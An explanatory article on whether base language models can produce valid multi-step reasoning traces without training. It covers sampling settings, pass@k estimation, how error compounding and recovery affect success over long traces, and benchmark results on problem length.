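# Can base language models sample valid multi-step reasoning traces without training?

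## What does it mean to sample a reasoning trace from a base model?

A base language model is a neural network trained to predict text, with no later training to follow instructions or solve problems. It can still write out a step-by-step solution to a mathematics question, because its training text contains many worked solutions. Researchers call the steps before the final answer a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. Some of these traces are correct and many are not. How often they are correct bears on a dispute over whether the extra training behind reasoning models, which companies began to release in 2024, taught those models to reason or drew out a skill the base model already had.

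### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, a model computes a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, the main stage of training, developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. These adjustments raise the probability the model gives to the tokens that actually came next in a huge body of web pages, textbooks, papers and code (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025, *Position*).

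Many developers then add mid-training, a shorter stage with the same objective and more carefully selected data. The term has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes, and the amount of data varies. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the Qwen3 models were trained on 30 trillion tokens of general text, followed by 5 trillion richer in science, code and reasoning. The best-documented case is the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of mid-training. The developers deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces in the mid-training data, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini generated many of the traces. In a trial with an earlier version of the mix, adding this material raised the base model's average mathematics score from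 43.1 to 48.7.

A recent base model may therefore have learned from many machine-written solutions before anyone samples from it. It can pick up specific wording from them. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) found that the word "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo 3's mid-training data.

Even so, base models are never optimised for correctness. A textbook may print a wrong answer on purpose and then explain the mistake, and a base model that continues a question in the same way has predicted that kind of text well. Chan and colleagues conclude that valid reasoning is incidental to what a base model was optimised for, and that a wrong output need not be a failed attempt at a right one. This is a good reason not to treat a low score as proof that the model can't reason. It matters less for measuring how often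 valid traces occur, because that frequency follows from the model's probabilities, whatever objective produced them.

Outside researchers can sample only from the base models that developers release, and most published measurements come from open models with about 1 to 70 billion parameters. Even in open families, some models have no public base version, such as Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter model.

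### Drawing a response

To sample a response, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it reaches a stop marker or a length limit. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, write the probability of a whole sequence as a product:

p(x₀, …, x_T) = p(x₀) × p(x₁ | x₀) × … × p(x_T | x₀, …, x_T₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and all earlier tokens. An early error therefore stays in the context for every later prediction. Because the factors multiply, the chance of a flawless trace can shrink as the trace gets longer.

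Experimenters usually reshape the probabilities before drawing a token. The program divides each of the model's raw scores u by a temperature T, so that token i has probability exp(u_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(u_j/T) over all tokens j. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives an example with four tokens whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1, their probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the top token's probability to 87%, and raising T to 2 reduces it to 45%. When T is near zero, the program takes the top token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

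*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling under the name nucleus sampling. The method keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, sets the other probabilities to zero, and rescales those it kept so they add up to 1. In the toy case, at a temperature of 1 and p = 0.95, the first three tokens add up to 98%, so the fourth drops out. This is meant to cut off a long tail of tokens that are each improbable but together common enough to derail a text.

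Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled base models at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, and found that results worsened at temperatures above 1. A success rate therefore depends on the prompt and sampling settings as well as the model.

### What counts as valid

Take a short word problem. A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each, sells 30 rolls, and divides the rest equally among 3 shelters. How many rolls does each shelter get? Repeated samples from one model might include all four of these traces:

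| Outcome | Steps | No false step | Valid after correction | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid trace | 6 × 8 = 48; 48 − 30 = 18; 18 ÷ 3 = 6 | yes | yes | yes |
| Right answer, wrong steps | 6 × 8 = 46; 46 − 30 = 18; 18 ÷ 3 = 6 | no | no | yes |
| Wrong answer after one slip | 6 × 8 = 42; 42 − 30 = 12; 12 ÷ 3 = 4 | no | no | no |
| Slip, then correction | 6 × 8 = 42; 42 − 30 = 12; "six eights are 48, so 48 − 30 = 18"; 18 ÷ 3 = 6 | no | yes | yes |

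Strict validity requires every step to follow from the problem and the earlier steps, and the final answer to be correct. Here, "valid trace" without qualification means a strictly valid trace. Validity after correction allows a false step if a later step retracts it and the final answer depends only on sound steps. Answer correctness depends only on the final answer, so it is by far the easiest criterion to check and the most common in published results.

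Annotation schemes differ on which steps to mark as incorrect once a trace contains an error. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find the first major mistake, a step that states something incorrect or that must be undone to reach the right solution. They labelled that step and everything after it as incorrect, so every line of the self-correcting roll trace would count as incorrect. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) proposed a rule better suited to long traces, under which a step that builds on an error is wrong but a step that repairs the error or starts afresh is right.

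The difference affects the accuracy of automatic checkers. Yang and colleagues tested three models trained to score reasoning steps, using only solutions with correct final answers. The three checkers were 98%, 93% and 79% accurate on error-free solutions, but 88%, 59% and 27% accurate on solutions that contained errors and then corrected them.

Real traces can be messier than the roll problem. Yue and colleagues print one from the base model Qwen2.5-7B on a competition question about how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The first attempt reaches an impossible negative number, which is marked as an error, and the trace restarts. It then reaches the false equation 900 = 1924 and restarts again. The last attempt reaches the correct answer, 73, despite two addition errors that cancel out. It gives 1924 for a sum that equals 2024, and 805 for one that equals 905. Yue and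 colleagues present the trace as a correct response. It passes on answer correctness but fails strict validity. It also fails validity after correction, because no later step repairs the two addition errors.

### Counting successes

Pass@1 is the probability that a single sampled response is right, averaged over the problems in a test. Pass@k is the share of problems on which at least one of k samples is right. Researchers normally score both by the final answer alone or, for code, by whether the program passes its tests.

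Pass@1 is an average over problems, so two models with the same score can differ in how often they solve each problem. A score of 50% could come from a model that solves every problem half the time, or from one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. With ten samples per problem, the first model would solve about 99.9% of the problems at least once, while the second would still solve 50%.

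Drawing exactly k samples per problem gives a noisy estimate of pass@k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead drew a larger number n, counted the c correct ones, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

for each problem before averaging. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of k-sample subsets that contain no correct response. Suppose that one of ten samples is correct and k is 5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five samples, of which C(9, 5) = 126 miss the correct one, and the estimate is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5. A tempting shortcut puts the observed success rate of 0.1 into 1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ and gets 0.41. Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut is biased; on average it comes out too low. Their own formula assumes that the samples are independent draws from the same prompt,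 a condition that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses because some later evaluations break it.

The best temperature depends on k. For a model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues got the highest pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the highest pass@100 at 0.8, since variety helps when only one of the 100 samples has to succeed.

A model can also reach the right answer by luck. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common test for these models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore checked some of the traces for rarely solved problems by hand.

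### What training would change

Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on chosen pairs of instructions and responses. The model is trained to predict only the response tokens, so it learns to produce similar responses to similar instructions. For example, Uesato and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on the written solutions in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They stopped after 70 updates, slightly more than two passes through the data, because the model's predictions on held-out solutions had begun to get worse. The solutions can also come from a stronger model, which is called distillation.

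Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) named, trains a model without written solutions. The model samples responses, an automatic check rewards only those with a correct final answer, and an algorithm shifts the weights to make rewarded responses more likely. Because the check covers only the final answer, a trace whose errors cancel out still earns the full reward. GRPO, the algorithm in most of the relevant comparisons, samples a group of responses to the same problem and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If two of eight samples are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, the rewards are identical and the group provides no signal for improvement, so the method depends on the starting model already reaching some right answers.

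### What "without training" allows

Sampling without training leaves the base model's weights fixed, but an experimenter can still reword the prompt, add worked examples to it, or supply the first few tokens of the response. The sampling program can draw many responses and take the most common answer. It can also use the model's own probabilities to favour some whole responses over others, as Karan and Du do with a sampler they call training-free, dataset-free and verifier-free.

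Other aids leave the weights unchanged but add outside information. An answer key or a set of unit tests shows which sample succeeded, and a second model trained to judge solutions adds information from its own training data. Pass@k also depends on this kind of help, since Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of the best of k samples when an oracle that knows the tests picks the sample.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" reports results that suggest how much an oracle helps, though they come from Codex-S, which was fine-tuned on code and so is not a base model. With one sample per problem, Codex-S solved 37.7% of 164 programming tasks. Choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token out of 100, which needs no outside information, raised this to 44.5%. Using the unit tests as an oracle to choose the sample raised it to 77.5%.

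### Three separate questions

People who ask whether a base model "can" produce a valid trace may mean any of three things. The weakest is that a valid trace has a nonzero probability. Under plain sampling it practically always does, because converting raw scores to probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. But a program that picks tokens uniformly at random also meets this standard. With a vocabulary of 100,000, it would write a given 50-token solution with probability 10⁻²⁵⁰. Yue and colleagues make the same point about astronomically large k, the number of samples drawn. Top-p sampling, however, excludes low-probability tokens, so a valid trace that needs one of them becomes impossible.

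A more useful question is whether a valid trace turns up within a practical number of samples. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) distinguishes this from whether a valid trace is possible at all, arguing that many correct responses are too improbable for finite sampling to find. If each sample succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent samples succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chen and colleagues show a programming problem on which their model's p was 0.005, which gives a 39% chance of success in 100 samples. If p were one in a million, a 50% chance of success would take about 693,000 samples. Even 1,024 wrong samples in a row are compatible with a p of about 0.003.

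The strictest test is whether a single sample is likely to be valid. This is what matters to someone who can't check the output, and the result can differ sharply from the result for many samples. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Yue and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 34.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, which is the average chance that one sample has the right answer. Its pass@256, the share of problems where at least one of 256 samples has the right answer, was 96.2%. Both figures count right answers rather than valid reasoning, so they are upper limits on the same rates for valid traces.

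## How should the chance of a valid trace fall with its length?

About a third of Qwen2.5-7B's single samples on MATH500 end in the right answer, but the probability of any particular solution it writes is tiny. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty per token. If a 600-token solution has a perplexity of 1.3, the geometric mean of its token probabilities is 1/1.3, or about 0.77, and the probability of the whole text is 1.3⁻⁶⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁶⁸. The value of 1.3 is illustrative, but at any similar perplexity we shouldn't expect to sample the same long solution twice.

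A high success rate is still possible because any valid trace will do, and there are enormously many of them. The chance of success is a sum over the whole set V of valid traces for a problem x:

P(valid | x) = Σ P(y | x), over all y in V

Suppose a model is certain of 373 tokens in a 600-token trace and chooses between two equally likely tokens at the other 227. It can write 2²²⁷ different texts, about 10⁶⁸, each with a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸. If all 227 choices are between harmless alternatives, such as "so" and "hence", every sample is valid. If one choice is instead between adding and subtracting, half of the samples are valid. The probability of each text is the same in both cases, so it gives almost no information about the success rate.

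### From tokens to steps

Differences in wording don't affect the calculation if the unit is a reasoning step. Let p_i be the probability that step i is correct given that all earlier steps were, counting every wording and every alternative step that keeps the trace valid. The probability that n steps are all correct is exactly p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. The steps don't need to be independent, because each factor is already conditional on the earlier steps being correct.

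If per-step accuracy is never above p and every valid solution takes at least n steps, the chance of success is at most pⁿ. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) gives a condition for a lower bound, called γ-local support. The condition is that, from any partial trace that can be extended to a correct solution, the model has a probability of at least γ > 0 of writing a next step that keeps it on a correct solution. Over n steps, this guarantees a success probability of at least γⁿ.

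They describe the condition as mild because the compute their search procedure needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/γ. With plain sampling, however, the guaranteed chance of a valid trace is multiplied by γ at each step, so if γ = 0.5, it is only about one in a million after 20 steps. Top-p sampling can remove even this guarantee.

The table shows pⁿ for four constant levels of per-step accuracy. It also gives the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of at least one valid trace, which is ln(0.05)/ln(1 − q) when each sample succeeds with probability q.

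| Per-step accuracy | Success over 20 steps | Samples needed | Success over 100 steps | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 24 | 0.00003 | about 113,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 7 | 0.006 | about 500 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 2 | 0.37 | 7 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.90 | 2 |

For a 95% chance of sampling at least one valid 20-step trace, a model with 95% accuracy per step needs only a few more samples than one with 99%. For a 100-step trace, it needs about 500 samples instead of 7, and someone still has to recognise the valid one.

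The same algebra can run in reverse, to find how long a task can get before success drops to a chosen rate s. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this length the horizon H. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a valid trace falls to one half at 69 steps. It stays at 95% or above for only about 5 steps.

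When p is close to 1, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), and halving the error rate doubles the horizon. For the horizon to go from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, per-step accuracy has to rise from 0.50 to 0.71, 0.84, 0.92, 0.96 and 0.98. Because the gains in accuracy shrink with each doubling, Sinha and colleagues conclude that progress can appear to be slowing on a test made of short tasks while the length of feasible tasks is growing exponentially.

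The formula also converts a fitted per-step accuracy into a length. In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) fitted an accuracy of 0.863 to the best of five chat models on a puzzle about alliances and rivalries, which gives a 50% horizon of 4.7 steps. Such figures depend on what the experimenter counts as a step. Merging two steps that each have an accuracy of 0.95 makes one step with an accuracy of 0.90, although the model hasn't changed.

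### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer then at Meta and New York University, used the product rule to argue against autoregressive language models, which produce each token from the ones before it. In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) wrote e for the probability that any token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially with n. He concluded that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

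How fast the chance falls depends on e. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) calculates that the chance of a correct text halves about every 70 tokens if e is 1%, and about every 700 if e is 0.1%. If half of a model's 600-token solutions are valid, its average e on those problems can only be about 0.12%. Miranda accepts the algebra but disputes its assumptions that e is constant, that errors are independent, and that a text never recovers from an error.

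Producing one token at a time isn't itself the flaw. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that the chain rule of probability lets anyone write any distribution over texts as a series of next-token predictions, including one that contains only valid proofs. But this shows only that a suitable next-token predictor exists, and training may not find it.

LeCun's slide draws a tree of correct answers inside the tree of all possible texts, though critics sometimes read it as assuming a single correct path. A version of the argument that does have this problem appears in the discussion under an online post, *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*. One commenter compared how probable a model's output and a typical human text would each be as human writing, and showed that the ratio shrinks exponentially with length. The poster replied that exponentially small ratios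 arise almost automatically with long sequences, and that what matters is whether each transition makes sense. The reply is right about validity, because a solution with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁸ can still be valid.

### Dependent errors and changing accuracy

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun calls independence "a very strong assumption." The argument doesn't need this assumption for strict validity. Let e_t be the probability that token t makes the text incorrect, given that everything before it was correct. The chance of a correct text is then exactly (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ), whether or not the errors are independent.

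Replacing these conditional rates with an average over all steps, including those that follow an error, can give the wrong estimate when errors are dependent. Suppose that 90% of the steps in a set of ten-step traces are correct. If errors are independent, about 35% of the traces are flawless. If the errors all fall in traces that are wrong at every step, 90% are flawless. If every trace has exactly one error, none are flawless. Clustering therefore raises the share of flawless traces for a given average.

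A trace fails strict validity at its first error, so that error's effect on later steps can't lower the chance of a valid trace. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) nevertheless warns that clustered errors can push the chance of a fully correct output below pⁿ, and Chapra and colleagues treat pⁿ as optimistic because an early error corrupts later steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) handles this correctly. It reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one, and notes that its upper bound on success holds however errors depend on one another, because the bound uses only error rates for steps that follow a correct history.

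Constant accuracy is a more doubtful assumption. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that matched words to whole numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. They then replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and controlled what share were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. These were instruction-tuned chat models, so the result may not hold exactly for base models.

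The drop in accuracy that occurs even when every earlier step is correct makes the chance of a strictly valid trace fall faster than pⁿ, with p taken from the early steps. Non-thinking models with more than 200 billion parameters barely showed this drop over 100 turns. The drop caused by earlier errors, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning, affects only traces that have already failed strict validity, but it makes them harder to rescue. The largest non-thinking models still showed self-conditioning, while Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering did not.

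*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for how early errors make later ones more likely. If a step with no earlier errors fails at rate q, and earlier errors add to that rate through a coefficient c, the failure rate at step t is about q(1 + c)^(t−1). With q = 1% and c = 0.02, it would be about 7% by step 100. The paper presents the formula as qualitative and doesn't estimate c from data.

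Accuracy could also improve along a trace, in which case the product need not fall to zero. If every error rate e_t is below 1, the product stays above zero whenever the sum of the error rates is finite. For example, if successive error rates were 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, more than half of all traces would be correct at any length. Whether real error rates fall fast enough has to be measured.

### If the model can recover

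In the online discussion of LeCun's argument, one commenter objected that a model writing out its reasoning can make a wrong estimate, revise it and finish with the right answer, so its chance of being wrong can go down as well as up. LeCun's defenders replied that a model trained to imitate finished human text gets few examples of its own kind of mistake being corrected, and they thought it would need an impossibly large collection of machine errors with corrections. The post's author answered that learning to correct small deviations as they arise might be enough. Machine-written reasoning traces, like those in Olmo 3's mid-training data, could supply some of the missing examples, to the extent that they include mistakes and corrections.

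A model with two states shows how much recovery could matter. A trace is either on track or off track. At each step, a trace that is on track goes off with probability e, now an error rate per step, and a trace that is off track returns with probability r. Let s_n be the chance of being on track after n steps. A trace can be on track because it was already and stayed there, or because it was off and came back:

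s_n = (1 − e) × s_(n−1) + r × (1 − s_(n−1))

The chance stops changing when s_n equals s_(n−1). Putting s in both places gives e × s = r × (1 − s), so s = r/(r + e). At that point, as many traces are leaving the track as returning to it. Starting from s₀ = 1, the full solution is

s_n = r/(r + e) + e/(r + e) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

The second term dies away exponentially and leaves a floor. With an error rate of 5% per step, the results are:

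| Recovery rate per step | On track after 20 steps | After 100 steps | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.006 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Even a 1% chance of recovery per step raises the figure at 100 steps from 0.6% to 17%. Miranda proposes testing a model of this kind against LeCun's formula. The proposed test uses a checker, such as the proof assistant Lean, to catch bad steps, so it goes beyond sampling from the base model alone.

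The same mathematics appears in a paper that LeCun cites to support the pessimistic view. *Faith and Fate* (2023) proves that when one operation is applied repeatedly, the success rate tends to at most c/(c + ε), where ε is the error rate and c is an upper limit on the recovery rate. A second version of the proof allows many valid chains of reasoning. The paper is pessimistic because it argues that c is far smaller than ε. It treats recovery as luck, where a step that starts from a wrong value happens to produce the right one. If a step has m possible results and errors fall evenly among them, c is about ε/m, and the long-run success rate is about 1/(m + 1). For a step with 1,000 possible results, that is 0.1%.

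This argument is sound for recoveries that happen by chance, but it doesn't cover those where the model redoes the step. In the baker problem, the trace that had reached 42 got back to 48 because the model wrote out the multiplication again ("six eights are 48"). We can't work out how often models do this, or how often they get it right, by counting possible results.

A system can also detect an error without repairing it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems of several language-model agents. In about a third of the runs, something in the system detected the fault, but nothing removed it. The sample contained only failures, so we can't use it to estimate r.

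Recovery raises the probability of validity after correction, but the probability of strict validity remains (1 − e)ⁿ whatever r is, because a trace with a false step cannot be strictly valid. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, use the weaker standard when they train a checker on a two-state model whose error and repair probabilities vary from step to step. Their "valid" state means that no error remains unresolved, so a trace whose errors have all been corrected counts as valid.

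Answer correctness benefits most, because it also counts traces whose errors happen to cancel out. In a multiplication test in *Faith and Fate*, 82.3% of the correct answers came from calculations with at least one error. So if answer correctness levels off as traces get longer, that is weak evidence that the model is correcting itself.

### Errors at a few decisive tokens

LeCun's formula counts tokens, but a wrong plus sign can ruin a solution that a different choice of conjunction would leave intact. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, split the n tokens of a text into k key tokens, with a high error rate, and n − k others with a very low one:

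P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Suppose that a 600-token solution has ten key tokens, each with a 5% chance of error, and that each of the other tokens has a 1 in 100,000 chance of error. The chance that the whole solution is correct is 0.60. If the solution is 1,200 tokens long but still has ten key tokens, the chance is 0.59. If it has twenty key tokens in 1,200, the chance is 0.35. A formula with one error rate for all tokens, fitted to the first case, would give 0.35 for any 1,200-token solution, which is too low for the one with ten key tokens.

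How success falls with length then depends on how k grows with n. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that k grows more slowly than n. If k grows with the logarithm of n, success falls as a power of n, which is much slower than exponential decay. If k grows with the square root of n, success falls faster than a power law but slower than an exponential. If k stops growing, success levels off.

The evidence Arbuzov and colleagues cite doesn't establish any of these. In the measurements they cite, about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. If that share were fixed, k would be proportional to n, and success would still fall exponentially, though more slowly. The measurements also concern ordinary prose rather than reasoning errors, and Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

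This distinction is most useful for separating long texts from long problems. A model that explains the same five-step solution at greater length need not lose much accuracy. But when a model multiplies longer numbers, each extra digit adds operations that have to be right, so the chance of a valid trace again falls exponentially in n, where n is now the number of operations instead of tokens.

### Averages over easy and hard problems

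So far p has described one problem, but benchmark scores average over many. The average of pⁿ over a set of problems is not the same as the average p raised to the power n. Jensen's inequality states that when a function curves upwards, its average value is at least its value at the average. The function pⁿ curves upwards for any n above 1, so

average of pⁿ ≥ (average of p)ⁿ

Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard problems, with per-step accuracies of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80. Suppose also that an experimenter can vary the length of each problem without changing these accuracies.

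| Steps | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average over problems | Average p (0.913) to the power n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.006 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.12 | 0.0001 |

The average success rate is below the rate for a medium problem at 5 steps, but about twenty times higher at 100 steps. By then, almost all the remaining successes come from easy problems, whose success rates fall slowly, so the average curve flattens even though success on each problem falls exponentially. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that the model was recovering from its errors or becoming more accurate as it went.

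If a benchmark's longer problems also have harder steps, the measured decay becomes steeper, which can hide the bias. Separating the two effects requires repeated samples of each problem, and problems that vary in length but use the same type of step.

Averaging also distorts estimates of how many samples to draw. If every 100-step problem in this test had the average success rate of 12%, about 23 samples would give a 95% chance of at least one valid trace. But the medium problem needs about 500 samples, and the hard one about 15 billion.

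## How does measured success change as problems grow?

Experimenters need three things to separate the effect of a solution's length from that of its difficulty: problems of adjustable length, steps that a program can check, and a model whose training data are known. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) had all three in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch only on synthetic word problems, so they knew which problem sizes the models had seen. Most other experiments on problem size used instruction-tuned or reasoning models, so their results apply only partly to base models.

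### A base model with a known training range

Each synthetic problem starts as a dependency graph, which records how each quantity is calculated from others. A program fills in the numbers and turns the graph into a story about zoo animals, schools or a film festival. A problem's size is the number of arithmetic operations in its graph.

Here is one of the school problems in simpler wording. Westhaven has 3 public high schools, 3 elementary schools, and 2 medical schools. Brightford has as many medical schools as Westhaven has schools in total, and Evervale has twice as many medical schools as Brightford. Evervale has as many elementary schools as its public high schools and Westhaven's medical schools combined. If Evervale has 22 schools in total, how many are public high schools?

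The solution first adds up Westhaven's schools to get 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. Brightford therefore has 8 medical schools and Evervale has 16. If Evervale has x public high schools, it has x + 2 elementary schools, so x + (x + 2) + 16 = 22 and x = 2. The original text also gives the numbers of elementary and high schools in Brightford, which the solution doesn't need, and it never states that a city's total is the sum of its three kinds of school. The model has to work out which quantities matter and in what order to find them, as well as do the arithmetic.

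The main base model was trained on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, and half of those tokens came from problems with 8 to 10. Each step in the training solutions defines a named quantity, so a program can rebuild a graph from the model's output and compare it with the true graph. A sample counts as correct only if the final answer is right and every quantity in the true graph appears, depends on the right earlier quantities and has the right value.

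Pass@k therefore comes very close to measuring valid traces here, not just right answers. The check ignores extra steps, so it would miss a false statement that the rest of the solution didn't use. It would also reject a sound solution that reached the answer a different way.

The base model's pass@128 was close to 100% on problems with 2 to 10 operations, above zero at 11 to 14, and near zero at 15 to 20. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues call this the performance ladder and describe the three levels as design targets. They placed the line between 14 and 15 operations to match what the model could and couldn't solve, so the division into three levels is partly their choice. The limit of 10 operations, however, comes from the training data.

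An unreliable model can still reach a pass@128 near 100%. Reinforcement learning later raised pass@1 on these problems without raising pass@128, so the base model's single samples had room to improve.

Constant per-step accuracy can't explain a result near zero on problems of 15 to 20 operations, assuming that each operation is one step and that pass@128 is 99% at ten operations. Reaching 99% takes a success rate of only 3.5% per sample, which implies a per-step accuracy of about 0.715. If accuracy stayed at that level, pass@128 would be 57% at 15 operations and 15% at 20, with an average of about 33% across that range. A better model would score higher than this, and so would the same model on a mixture of easier and harder problems. Under these assumptions, per-step accuracy must have dropped once the problems outgrew the training range. The limit of 1,024 tokens per response doesn't explain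 the drop, because versions of the model with further training solved some of the longest problems under the same limit.

### How well does pⁿ fit?

The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark, by Chapra and colleagues, tests the formula pⁿ more directly because it keeps each puzzle's rules fixed and varies the number of steps from 5 to 50. In one puzzle the model rearranges a 3 × 3 grid, and in another it updates seven variables that must always hold different digits. The third is the puzzle about alliances and rivalries, with ten characters. All five models tested were chat models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Each attempted 40 problems at every length, and the researchers fitted one value of p to each model's results on each puzzle.

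The table compares pⁿ with the measured share of right answers for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the best overall score.

| Puzzle and fitted p | 5 steps: predicted / measured | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables, 0.987 | 94% / 98% | 88% / 90% | 77% / 68% | 52% / 55% |
| Grid, 0.929 | 69% / 58% | 48% / 25% | 23% / 8% | 3% / 10% |
| Alliances, 0.863 | 48% / 35% | 23% / 5% | 5% / 0% | 0.1% / 5% |

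With 40 problems per length, a measured success rate can easily be off by 10 to 15 percentage points. Even so, the formula fits the variables puzzle well and the other two badly. On the grid, success falls faster than predicted at first and then levels off at around 10%. The 4.7-step horizon for the alliances puzzle also seems too long, because Claude solved only 35% of the problems at 5 steps.

Some of the successes on larger problems don't have valid traces. At least one step was wrong in 21% of Claude's correct answers on the grid, 56% on the alliances puzzle and 8% on the variables puzzle. A mixture of easy and hard problems could also flatten the curve, and the benchmark can't separate the two causes because each model answered each problem only once.

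On the variables puzzle, DeepSeek's chat model solved 38% of the 5-step problems and 53% of the 20-step ones, where the fitted formula gives 79% and 40%. Accumulated errors can't explain so many failures at 5 steps. A formula a × pⁿ, in which a is the chance that the model can handle the task at all, would fit these results better. The DeepSeek figures are hard to reconcile with Chapra and colleagues' claim that pⁿ explains over 90% of the variance on the grid and variables puzzles.

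Sinha and colleagues removed most possible causes of early failure by using a running-total task in which the prompt supplies both the numbers and the order to add them in. They tested instruction-tuned Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and all except the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. Yet the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

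First-turn accuracy therefore predicted performance on long runs poorly. Larger models stayed accurate for longer, even though the task needed no extra knowledge and the smaller models could already do a single step. When Sinha and colleagues instead asked for many additions in one turn, the reasoning model GPT-5 could do 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If GPT-5 never corrected an error, its accuracy per addition must have been about 99.99%. These results are from 2025, and today's models may do better. The results are also weak evidence of how a base model would perform on the same task.

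Self-conditioning, the rise in errors after earlier errors, is more likely to carry over to base models. Sinha and colleagues suggest that it happens because a model tends to produce the most likely continuation of its context. Pretraining teaches a base model to do this, so the effect could well be as strong there or stronger. Qwen3's thinking mode doesn't show the effect, but that mode is a product of reinforcement learning, so the result isn't evidence that base models would avoid it.

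### Do long tasks fail faster than geometric decay predicts?

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open-weight chat models as agents on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. The agents could read files, run commands and search the web. Average success fell from 76% on tasks that would take a person up to 5 minutes to 51% on tasks that would take 30 to 120 minutes.

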